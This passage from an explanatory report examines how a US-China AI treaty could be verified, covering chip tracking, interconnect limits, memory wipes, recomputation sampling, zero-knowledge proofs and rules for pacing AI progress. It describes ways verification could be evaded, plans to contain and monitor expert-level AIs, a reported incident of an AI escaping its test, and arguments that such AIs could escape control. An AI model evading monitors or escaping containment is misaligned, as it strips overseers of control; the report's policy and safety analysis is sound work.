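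Alexander first applies the 98.5% figure to all existing chips, then concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. The second claim does not follow from the first. If China had a tenth of the world's chips and all the missing chips were Chinese, the missing 1.5% of the world's chips would be 15% of China's, and American inspectors would see only 85% of China's chips.

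### Smuggled chips

The customer records are the weaker part of the estimate. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know its chips were ending up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). If that is true, even the company with the best sales records did not know where all its chips had gone.

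Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Nvidia had shipped seven million chips by October 2025, and 1.5% of that is 105,000. Because Blackwell chips are more powerful than H100s, and other companies make AI chips too, 1.5% of the world's compute at that time was perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The low smuggling estimate would fit within that margin, but the high one would be several times too big.

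Smuggled chips may still be traceable, however. In *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the research group C4ADS used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China. It looked at purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. That sum would buy 115,000 H100s at Alexander's price of $40,000 each, though not all of the importer's chips necessarily went to China. C4ADS had no power to enter buildings or demand company records, and inspectors given those powers by a treaty could do much more.

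Finding chips smuggled into China depends heavily on whether the Chinese government helps. If it wanted to comply, its police could probably find most of them, since the users are in China and need electricity and repairs. But these would also be the obvious chips to hide if the government wanted to cheat, because Nvidia's records would place them in another country. Huawei chips pose a different problem, because their sales records would come from the country being inspected.

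Nobody outside China has a firm total to compare with its declaration either. Besides using Huawei's chips and smuggled ones, Chinese companies rent compute in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented amount at about one million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Inspectors could find those chips in the host countries, but they also need the number of chips on China's territory, which can differ greatly from an estimate of the compute China uses.

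### The next three years

By the time of Plan A's deal in 2029, today's chips will make up a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that this compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 36, so the chips in use now would provide less than 3% of the total in late 2029. The 98.5% figure could therefore be right for 2029 even if it is too high for today's chips, provided governments keep better track of chip sales in the meantime.

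The same growth makes the remainder larger in absolute terms. On those assumptions, 1.5% of the compute in late 2029 would equal about half of the world's AI compute today.

Better tracking between now and 2029 would therefore help more than a perfect search for old chips. The US government promised in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to enforce its controls on AI chips more strictly, but it has not settled on a policy. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but think something in between is more likely (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*, 2 December 2026).

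Technology could make tracking chips cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, compares three ways to check an exported chip's location. Inspector visits work well but take a lot of labour. Video tours are cheaper, but a cheat could stage one or generate the footage with AI. The third method is to send the chip a message from a trusted server nearby and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres from the server.

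A timing check can confirm that a chip is still in Singapore, but if the chip stops responding, someone has to find out whether it broke or left the country. Scher and colleagues add that the chips in use when they wrote had no tracking software and that owners could refuse to install it. They suggest bundling the software with security updates, which might persuade ordinary owners, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

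*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares on-chip location checks with physical inspections, and notes that inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. For an agreement in the next few years, people would probably have to count most of the chips themselves, using timing checks to decide which sites to visit first.

Once the chips are in registered data centres, both governments know where they are and who owns them, but not what they are computing. An inspector who counts 10,000 chips in a building sees the same racks whether the chips are running a model to answer customers' questions or training one that the agreement forbids.

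## Checking what registered data centres do

Both treaty plans would let people keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was secretly training a new model on chips declared for inference. Researchers call this inference-only verification.

Few companies or governments would let inspectors read everything on their machines, because the machines hold secret model weights and customers' private conversations. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to show inspectors whether the chips were used for training while revealing little else. Below, "the host" means the country or company that runs a data centre, and the inspectors work for the other country.

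Inspectors only need to slow training on registered chips to the point where a host that wanted to cheat could do more with any chips it had hidden. Slowing it further would achieve little. If 1.5% of chips are hidden, training on the other 98.5% has to run about 66 times slower than normal. If only 0.1% are hidden, the optimistic end of Plan A's range, it has to run about a thousand times slower. The required slowdown also grows as countries build more registered data centres. With ten times the registered compute and the same hidden stock, it rises from 66 times to about 660.

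### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews to work out how states could check AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They divide the job into two parts. Inspectors have to check that the computing a host declares is what it says it is and follows the rules, and they have to check that the host is not doing any computing it has left out. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence:

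- **Security features in the chips.** The chips log their own work for confidential analysis. This gives the most detailed picture, but the inspectors have to trust whoever designed and made the chips.
- **Network taps.** Separate devices copy the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the host declared. Hosts could add some versions to existing data centres.
- **Physical sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments show roughly how much computing the chips did. Inspectors repeat some of the declared work and check that the declarations add up to the total.
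- **Whistleblower programmes.** Staff can report violations confidentially, with protection and perhaps rewards.
- **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence.** Each government uses its own spies, hackers and intercepted communications.

Any one layer could in principle be enough if it were complete, and several incomplete layers could still be a strong deterrent. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a host would escape all three only one time in eight.

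The last three layers need little new technology, so a treaty could start with them. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Fewer people may need to know as AI does more of the engineering. The three technical layers don't have this problem, but Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

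Plan A focuses on technical methods that work with existing chips. It covers security features inside the chips only briefly, perhaps because attackers keep breaking them and because China would have to trust an American chip designer such as Nvidia. Its main proposals are limiting the links between racks, wiping memory, recording traffic for inspectors to check later, and using zero-knowledge proofs if they come to require little enough computation.

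### Limits on the links between racks

Data centres keep their chips in racks, and a current Nvidia rack holds 72 of them. During training, many copies of a model learn from different data and must exchange updates to their weights every few seconds to combine what they have learned. During inference, each copy answers its own users and doesn't need to communicate with the others. A limit on traffic between racks should therefore slow training drastically and leave inference almost unaffected.

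*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more bandwidth training needs than running a model, using DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of training updates is about 1.3 terabytes. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much every ten seconds, it needs about 260 gigabytes per second. When running the model, a rack of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. Training therefore uses nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth.

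Most AI data centres have a fast back-end network between racks and a separate front-end network that carries users' requests and the answers. Plan A would physically remove the back-end network. Inspectors would also have to limit the speed of the front-end network, because it may be about a quarter as fast as the back-end one.

Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second for each rack. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, has one terabyte of updates. Sending them would take 1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, conventional training would run about 10,000 times slower, well beyond the thousandfold target.

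Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small trial of the idea on 30 July 2026, using four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers. Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second from one server to the other, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. They also tested images and video, because some researchers worried that large files would exceed the proposed limit of one megabyte per second. Image generation came close, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. Video needed less because each clip took so long to generate.

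The main weakness is that some training methods exchange updates much less often, which by one rough estimate could reduce the slowdown at 10 megabytes per second from 10,000-fold to about tenfold. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried such a method, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their monitor easily detected. A monitor that raises an alarm is therefore harder to evade than a speed limit. Nobody has shown how well either would work against such methods in a data centre with thousands of racks.

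The trial also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This kind of training consists largely of inference, with comparatively little exchange of updates. Developers use it heavily to improve their best models, so a limit that stopped only conventional training would leave an important method of improvement unrestricted.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple software for monitoring link limits would take a couple of person-weeks to install, and inspectors would see only the amount of traffic, not its content. But in their prototype the host's own software measured the traffic, so inspectors would have to trust the host completely. A treaty would need separate devices that inspectors could examine. They report that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype that enforces the limit with separate network processors.

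Loading an approved model is a practical problem, because at 10 megabytes per second a one-terabyte model would also take 28 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the host first send the weights to a server that the inspectors trust, which would confirm that the model is on the approved list before passing it on at full speed. One of the people who wrote Plan A's verification proposals has added that the limit should cover traffic into the racks as well as out of them. That may be awkward for AI that watches computer screens or controls robots, because it has to receive a lot of video.

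### Memory wipes

A link limit controls how fast training results can leave a rack, but not how much can build up inside it. To prevent that buildup, inspectors could have the host regularly erase each rack's memory and reload only an approved model. A link limited to 10 megabytes per second can carry 864 gigabytes a day, which is less than one full set of updates for a trillion-weight model, so a rack wiped daily could never finish sending one.

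The inspectors need proof that the host erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the inspectors send the machine a random starting number. The machine uses it to calculate enough other numbers to fill its entire memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers stored at randomly chosen locations. If the machine returns the correct numbers every time, its memory has no room for anything else.

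A machine could also answer correctly by calculating each number when asked, so the inspectors set a deadline too short for this. In the test, the deadline was one millisecond, in which a processor could do about 40,900 calculations, and the inspectors would ask only for numbers that take at least 65,536 calculations to reproduce.

The engineers first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and erased over 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. They then tested it on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. From those results, they estimate that one tray of a newer GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes. This estimate comes from a corrected calculation, because an earlier version of their post left out part of the security requirement.

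That figure covers working memory but not disks, which are much slower. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160, and took over an hour and a half to fill one terabyte. Amodo Design calculates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours to fill. The 24-hour figure is widely repeated, but it is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives at once might reduce it.

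Disks also have spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach. An outside reading of Amodo Design's figures suggests that more than 100 terabytes would remain unwiped across a full rack. The firm expects to reduce the unwiped memory to less than one gigabyte by using a minimal operating system, but that figure apparently excludes the disks' spare storage.

In the discussion that followed, Plan A's author pointed out that the disks could sit outside the racks. Inspectors would then have no disks to wipe, and the time might fall to about 43 minutes. The author had imagined this arrangement from the start but might have left it out of the published plan. If it works, the most alarming numbers from the test are mostly a reason to keep disks out of the racks.

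A daily 43-minute wipe would take a rack out of service 3% of the time, and a weekly 24-hour wipe would do so 14% of the time. Wiping does not require inspectors to trust the host's hardware or the host to reveal any secrets. Its known weakness is that information can survive in any memory the wipe misses, including memory in the network equipment. Nobody has yet demonstrated a simultaneous wipe of a whole rack, let alone a data centre.

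### Recorded traffic and sampled recomputation

Link limits and memory wipes make training difficult, but they don't show what the chips did. To find that out, inspectors need a record of the work and a way to check it.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, proposes a system that works as follows:

1. Network taps copy all traffic into and out of a group of chips. They turn it into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal the data.
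2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The host keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the host has to enter the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers at its own site.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the result with the original.
5. The inspectors learn whether the sample passed. If it failed, they might also learn which hashes were involved.

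The host cannot later pass off altered data as the original, because the hashes would no longer match. It also doesn't know which computations the inspectors will pick.

Successfully repeating a computation does not by itself show that the chips were doing inference, since a computer can repeat a training step just as faithfully. An outside assessment in July 2026 raised this as an open problem in Plan A. The Plan A author replied that inspectors would have a list of approved models and inference software, and that a computation would pass only if something on the list reproduced the result. This seems to solve the problem, but both countries would then have to approve software updates as well as new models.

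Cankaya's system could also check how people use the models. AI inspectors inside the isolated computers could read samples and look for forbidden uses, such as help with weapons. Judging use would be much less clear-cut than checking a model against a list, and reading the samples would give the inspectors' software more access to users' conversations.

#### How sampling catches a cheat

Repeating every computation would require a second data centre, so inspectors would check only a small fraction, f. Each false computation then escapes with probability 1 − f. If there are n of them, and the inspectors choose at random, all of them escape with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

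1 − (1 − f)^n

If the inspectors check 0.1% of computations, the chances are:

| False computations | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A host that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time, so Cankaya thinks a modest sampling rate could deter it. But the inspectors would also have to limit the size of each computation. Otherwise the host might do serious training in a few hundred large computations before anyone noticed.

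Cankaya also uses the formula the other way round, to show that the number of checks does not have to grow with the data centre. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspectors can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the work was false. But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million requests. To catch a host after a few thousand false requests, the inspectors would have to check about 17 million requests a day instead of 3,000.

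#### Exact repetition

The method works best if repeating a computation gives exactly the same answer. Because AI chips round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the last digits. That order can depend on how many requests a chip handles at once, so the same request may produce slightly different results. If the inspectors tolerated these differences, a host could hide information in them.

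Engineers can write software that always does the arithmetic in the same order. The July assessment predicted that this would slow the chips down, but a commenter pointed out that two AI companies already use such software in production training. DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown, and Thinking Machines, an American company, reports about 5%. Cankaya thinks that hosts could avoid even this slowdown by recording how many requests each chip handled together, along with details of the hardware and software, so that a replay could reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a small model of four billion weights.

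A critic of Cankaya's proposal objects that demonstrating exact repetition on one model is very different from achieving it across an entire fleet. Some operations have no reproducible version, and any software update could break the match. The critic also objects to the loss of speed, but the experience of DeepSeek and Thinking Machines suggests that this objection is exaggerated. Maintaining the match is a more serious problem, because a treaty would cover many companies with different software, and every unexplained mismatch could become a diplomatic incident.

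#### Whom each side has to trust

Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they never got beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya would therefore let each country rely on its own hardware. The host, the inspectors and a third party would each supply some of the isolated computers, and no result could leave until all of them agreed. The only parts both countries would have to trust are simple ones they can examine, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light.

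Plan A's version is simpler. Only the inspectors would have to trust the computers that repeat the work, so the host would have to let a rival's machines process its secrets. The host could protect itself by limiting how fast data can leave those machines. At a thousand bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But a clever training method or a politician's private conversation might fit into a few pages. Plan A would publish most training methods anyway, so leaked conversations are probably the larger problem.

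Under a newer idea, the host would keep control of the computers that repeat the work. Inspectors would check only that each result came from small amounts of data and computing, starting from a fixed model. Even a million tokens of input is only about two megabytes, while a large training run needs around a million times more data. This approach would avoid most of the risk to secrets, but outside researchers have not yet established whether it works.

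The taps themselves look affordable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much busier links inside would cost about 0.2–1.5%, and would have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record. The German stock exchange already uses similar taps to keep time-stamped records of trading.

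The known weakness is that a host might get information past the taps by another physical route. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jamming to keep any such route very slow, and guards and cameras to prevent tampering with the equipment. Much of this is still a design. Nobody has built the tamper-resistant device that would remove hidden signals from the traffic, and Cankaya says the analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped.

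### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A host could use one to prove that an approved model produced a particular answer, without showing anyone the model's weights. Because the host would generate the proof on its own computers, inspectors would no longer need to put their machines near the host's secrets, though they would still need taps to check that the proofs referred to real traffic.

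The problem is that these proofs take a lot of computing. In an experiment for the July assessment that used very small models, a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. Plan A had treated such proofs as too computationally demanding for now.

The discussion of the assessment changed that judgement. The Plan A author had assumed that the host would need to prove every token, and conceded that this was an oversight. If inspectors choose tokens at random, the host could prove one token in every billion with 0.1% of its compute. The author then added that, according to experts, each proof would also have to cover all the preceding text, which for a conversation of 10,000 tokens would take about 10,000 times as much compute. The assessor replied that the host could publish hashes of its intermediate results so that each proof had to cover only one step, but they did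 not settle the question.

The assessor also found a mistake in the other direction. The original estimate assumed that each false step could carry one token, so a host could secretly send only a few gigabytes before it was likely to be caught. Each step could actually carry around 30 kilobytes, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes. The assessor still considered this tolerable, because 30 terabytes is enough for only 30 full sets of updates to a trillion-weight model, far fewer than a normal training run exchanges, and a rack limited to 10 megabytes per second would need more than a month to send it.

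Cankaya gives a more encouraging figure from a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a computation of 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The chip could do the original computation in well under a second, so the proof took perhaps a few thousand times as long, rather than a million. The difference is partly because zkLLM proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the July experiment reproduced the chip's exact rounding.

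At that speed, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet.

Such proofs require the least trust between the two countries, but everyone has to trust the software. Errors in proof software have sometimes allowed people to "prove" false statements. Most proof systems hide the model's weights but reveal its basic design. Nobody has yet combined efficient proofs with the exact arithmetic of a large commercial model.

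Inspectors would have to check training as well as inference, because Plan A allows some training under agreed rules. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argues that similar proofs could work for training. It points out that existing limits on training compute depend on companies' own reports because there is no technical way to check compliance.

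### When a check fails

A failed check does not always mean somebody cheated. A stray particle from space can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and inspection software can contain bugs. Cankaya says the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation. But if they accepted every excuse, a host could pass off cheating as a malfunction.

The number of requests makes this harder. If inspectors checked 17 million a day and only one in a million failed by accident, they would have 17 failures to investigate every day. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are normal, then having both countries agree on how to investigate the rest. Each step of an investigation would reveal a little more of the host's data until the inspectors could tell a fault from a violation.

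Plan A has no detailed procedure for this kind of dispute. The MIRI agreement gives a suspected country five days to explain itself, but 17 new cases a day would overwhelm a procedure designed for diplomats. Technical staff would have to resolve nearly all the cases, and the governments would need to decide in advance how many unexplained failures they would accept.

### Cost and readiness

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya's estimates for network taps are broadly consistent with these figures.

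Running costs could be higher. Reproducible software might reduce a data centre's output by 5% and daily 43-minute wipes by another 3%, not counting the cost of guards or of the computers that repeat the work. A host that used every method might therefore lose nearly a tenth of its output. Cankaya wants the total cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%. The 1% target looks realistic only if inspectors can do without frequent wipes and reproducible software barely reduces output.

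Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. He has a stake in the field, since he recently recommended grants to organisations that work on it. Many of the components exist, but they have to work together even when a determined government tries to defeat them, and the published tests so far cover only a few chips or a single server.

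Larger trials are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in summer 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and will publish the results even if they are bad. The Lucid trial is probably more informative, because most earlier tests measured whether a method works when nobody is seriously attacking it.

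Political support is also growing. According to Amodo Design, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing the development of automated AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and policy could make later agreements easier by reducing the cost and security risks of verification. He is less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed checks face severe political obstacles. The methods for registered data centres would not cover those systems.

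In Plan A's scenario, governments sign a deal in 2029. Verification technology that takes one to two years to develop would be ready by then if they began serious work by 2027. If they waited until they signed, it would not be ready by the end of the scenario's six-month halt, and they would have to extend the halt or restart with the simplest measures, such as disconnected cables, on-site inspectors and whistleblower protection.

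## Setting the pace of AI development

Governments have to choose a limit before inspectors can enforce it. Plan A would let AI keep improving until about 2035 and then stop it near the level of the best human experts. The MIRI agreement would stop general AI from improving almost at once, with no end date.

### Plan A's moving ceiling

After the six-month halt that opens the deal, the United States and China would cap AI capabilities. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that they would then raise the cap in both countries at the same time and rate. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion and keep progress closer to its historical pace. Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

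The two governments would not go as slowly as they could, because delay has dangers too. Alexander worries about covert projects and a collapse of the deal, and also that chips and methods will keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI. Anyone could hide a machine of that size, so inspectors could no longer verify a treaty. The world would also still face nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. As safety research made AI less dangerous, these other risks would matter more, until further delay did more harm than good. Alexander thinks that point is decades rather than centuries away.

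Plan A also restricts how AI improves. It favours adding chips over developing better methods, partly because a covert project can copy a method but not a guarded data centre. Extra chips also let developers accept a safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost efficiency of building a safer system.

The usual example is how models reason. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people and other AI systems check it for signs of bad intentions. A more efficient model might reason in long strings of numbers that nobody can read. In a race, a company that refused to use this method would fall behind. Under a deal, both countries could ban it and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so even if readable reasoning needed ten times as many chips, about two years of growth would cover the difference.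 But the extra chips would speed up a race if the deal collapsed.

Better methods would still matter a great deal. In an estimate of how much a covert project could learn from published research, one of Plan A's authors assumes that half of all progress would come from methods and data, and half from more compute.

### Can regulators hold back better methods?

Plan A relies partly on incentives. If companies have to publish their methods, rivals can copy them, so inventing new ones is less profitable. But researchers also like to publish, and a company can still benefit from being first. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean accepted the point about researchers in a podcast interview and said the plan would have to rely mostly on regulation.

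Another commenter there uses a short story to explain why regulators might fail. In the story, India's leading AI company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics sense that the model has also become smarter, although standard tests don't show it, and they find the paper too vague to reproduce. They write to the American regulator, whose 200 staff are also dealing with a biased European model, a Brazilian model that is too persuasive, and an ocean data centre that harms fish.

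By the time the Americans have made any progress with India, the Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, a report suggests that models trained this way may be more likely to scheme. After another month, the regulator reaches the president, who has to persuade other leaders to give up something their companies already use.

The commenter concludes that governments could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and that companies and countries willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. AI assistants might help the regulators, but the commenter doubts they would fix the dysfunction.

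The Indian story is a harder case than the continual-learning dispute in Plan A's scenario because nobody knows there is anything to ban until several companies depend on it. In the continual-learning dispute, everybody could see early on what the new method was and why it mattered.

Slowing progress by a factor of two would still be worth a lot, though. If efficiency normally triples each year, the gains over ten years are:

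| Speed of algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency over ten years |
|---|---|
| Usual speed | 59,000-fold |
| Half the usual speed | 243-fold |
| A tenth of the usual speed | 3-fold |

A 243-fold gain would greatly help a covert project, but much less than a 59,000-fold gain would. The team never expected to stop algorithmic progress completely, because AI safety research produces some as a side effect.

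Regulators could also limit the total effort that goes into improving AI, so that they would not have to judge each new method. In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked for tools to pace development, the team suggested four rules in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It wrote them for American regulators but thinks international rules would be broadly similar:

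- **A pause.** Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training.
- **Fixed shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, and publish the results of that research. At most 5% is left for making AI more capable.
- **Older models.** Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
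- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors work inside each company and estimate the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe. The government sets a maximum.

Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from research that makes AI more capable, and much of it would do both. If a company passed off capabilities research as safety research, its competitors could use the discoveries it had paid for.

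Fixed shares would have limited the damage in the Indian story, because auditors can measure how a company uses its chips without understanding every dataset. But the AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time from this rule to come while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. A limit on risk would slow companies down when it mattered most, but it would depend on the kind of expert judgement that the commenter distrusts. Companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

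The team's example of a limit is a 1% risk of catastrophe a month for each company. With three companies, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The team calls this enormously high by the standards of aviation, but estimates that going at full speed would carry a 75% risk. A longer slowdown needs a much stricter monthly limit. Over the ten years of Plan A, a limit of 1% a month would make catastrophe almost certain. To keep the total risk below 10%, each company would have to stay below about 0.03% a month, and assessors would have to distinguish between risks far too small for anyone to measure today.

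### The pause at expert level

The two governments would stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s. By then, AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Rodriguez and Cox, who wrote up the Kokotajlo interview, say these systems would be like people, but cheaper and faster, and their population would double once or twice a year.

Plan A stops there because such systems should be able to do most of the research needed to make superintelligence safe, while people can still keep them under control. Alexander describes keeping them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams would constantly attack the defences to find weaknesses. Researchers would also deliberately create misaligned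 AIs, under strict containment, to learn how they behave. Alexander accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would next use these controls while they learned to train expert-level AIs that were honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of those AIs would then work on designs that people could understand thoroughly or even prove safe. Alexander expects the AIs to put in tens of billions of researcher-years.

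The team therefore cares more about what happens during a slowdown than about its length. One author thinks that five years with capable AI assistants and a large safety tax could reduce the danger more than ten years paused at a low level of capability. Research on weak models may not apply to stronger ones, much as safety work from before the transformer might have helped little afterwards. The author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they simply cap compute for ten years, and 20% if they do not slow down.

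These are one person's guesses. Kokotajlo is less hopeful and gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. The large gap between the two kinds of ten-year slowdown also depends on the assumption that regulators can protect useful safety research while holding back dangerous work. If the Indian story is realistic, the result might be closer to 50% than to 95%.

#### Would AI stay at that level?

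One commenter on the announcement finds it hard to believe that millions of human-level AIs could exist for years, with all their methods public, while people remained free to decide whether to hand over power. The commenter later predicted that if something like Plan A began, superintelligence would arrive within a few years.

Someone might use the permitted AIs for forbidden research. The team answers that monitoring would make this hard, and that research on registered chips would be visible and regulated. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments also make sure that publicly released models are bad at AI research.

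The critic is more worried about the AIs themselves, and argues that a million systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape any political order, however strict its rules. Kokotajlo replies that the disagreement seems to be about whether control would work on AIs up to expert level, and whether researchers could then solve alignment within a couple of years. The pause would last longer if alignment took longer, and governments would have to pause at a lower level of capability if control did not work at expert level.

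Pausing at a lower level of capability is a sensible fallback, but governments would have to recognise the danger in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports this doubt to some extent, since the AI that escaped from its test was well below the level at which Plan A would pause. Plan A's data centres would be much more secure than that test, but the AIs inside them would also be much better at finding weaknesses.

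Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI can do the safety research. Early human-level systems might not be able to solve the hardest problems, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They accept that the approach might work, but call it "an irresponsible gamble".

### The MIRI agreement's thresholds

The draft treaty limits training directly. It measures a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The rules are:

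| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

Before starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show the Coalition Technical Body all its training code and data. The Technical Body could examine the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. Hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, since sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach it.

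The upper limit is below what leading developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times as much as the treaty would allow. The treaty would set a separate limit for older models because 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall those copies, but they could limit how much anyone improved them.

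Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can predict these before training, so they limit computation and leave a wide margin. Algorithmic progress would gradually use up the margin. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit. If efficiency tripled every year, in less than six years developers could match those models without exceeding the limit.

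That is the main reason the treaty also bans research on better methods. Without the ban, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think governments should not do even if they could. Researchers might also find an entirely different approach to AI that needed far less compute. The ban would cover model designs, training methods and the preparation of training data, but not better ways of prompting an existing model. The Technical Body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology.

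Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Deciding what research to forbid may be harder. A member of the MIRI team admitted in an online discussion that they did not yet have good answers about the ban's details.

Plan S's short scenario has a similar ban, under which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review of the scenario, doubts that a taboo would be enough. The reviewer expects such a slowdown to require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between acceptable and forbidden research is much less clear than it is for cloning. On this view, the treaty needs limits on both training and research, but the limits on research are harder to enforce.

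### Limiting the chips instead

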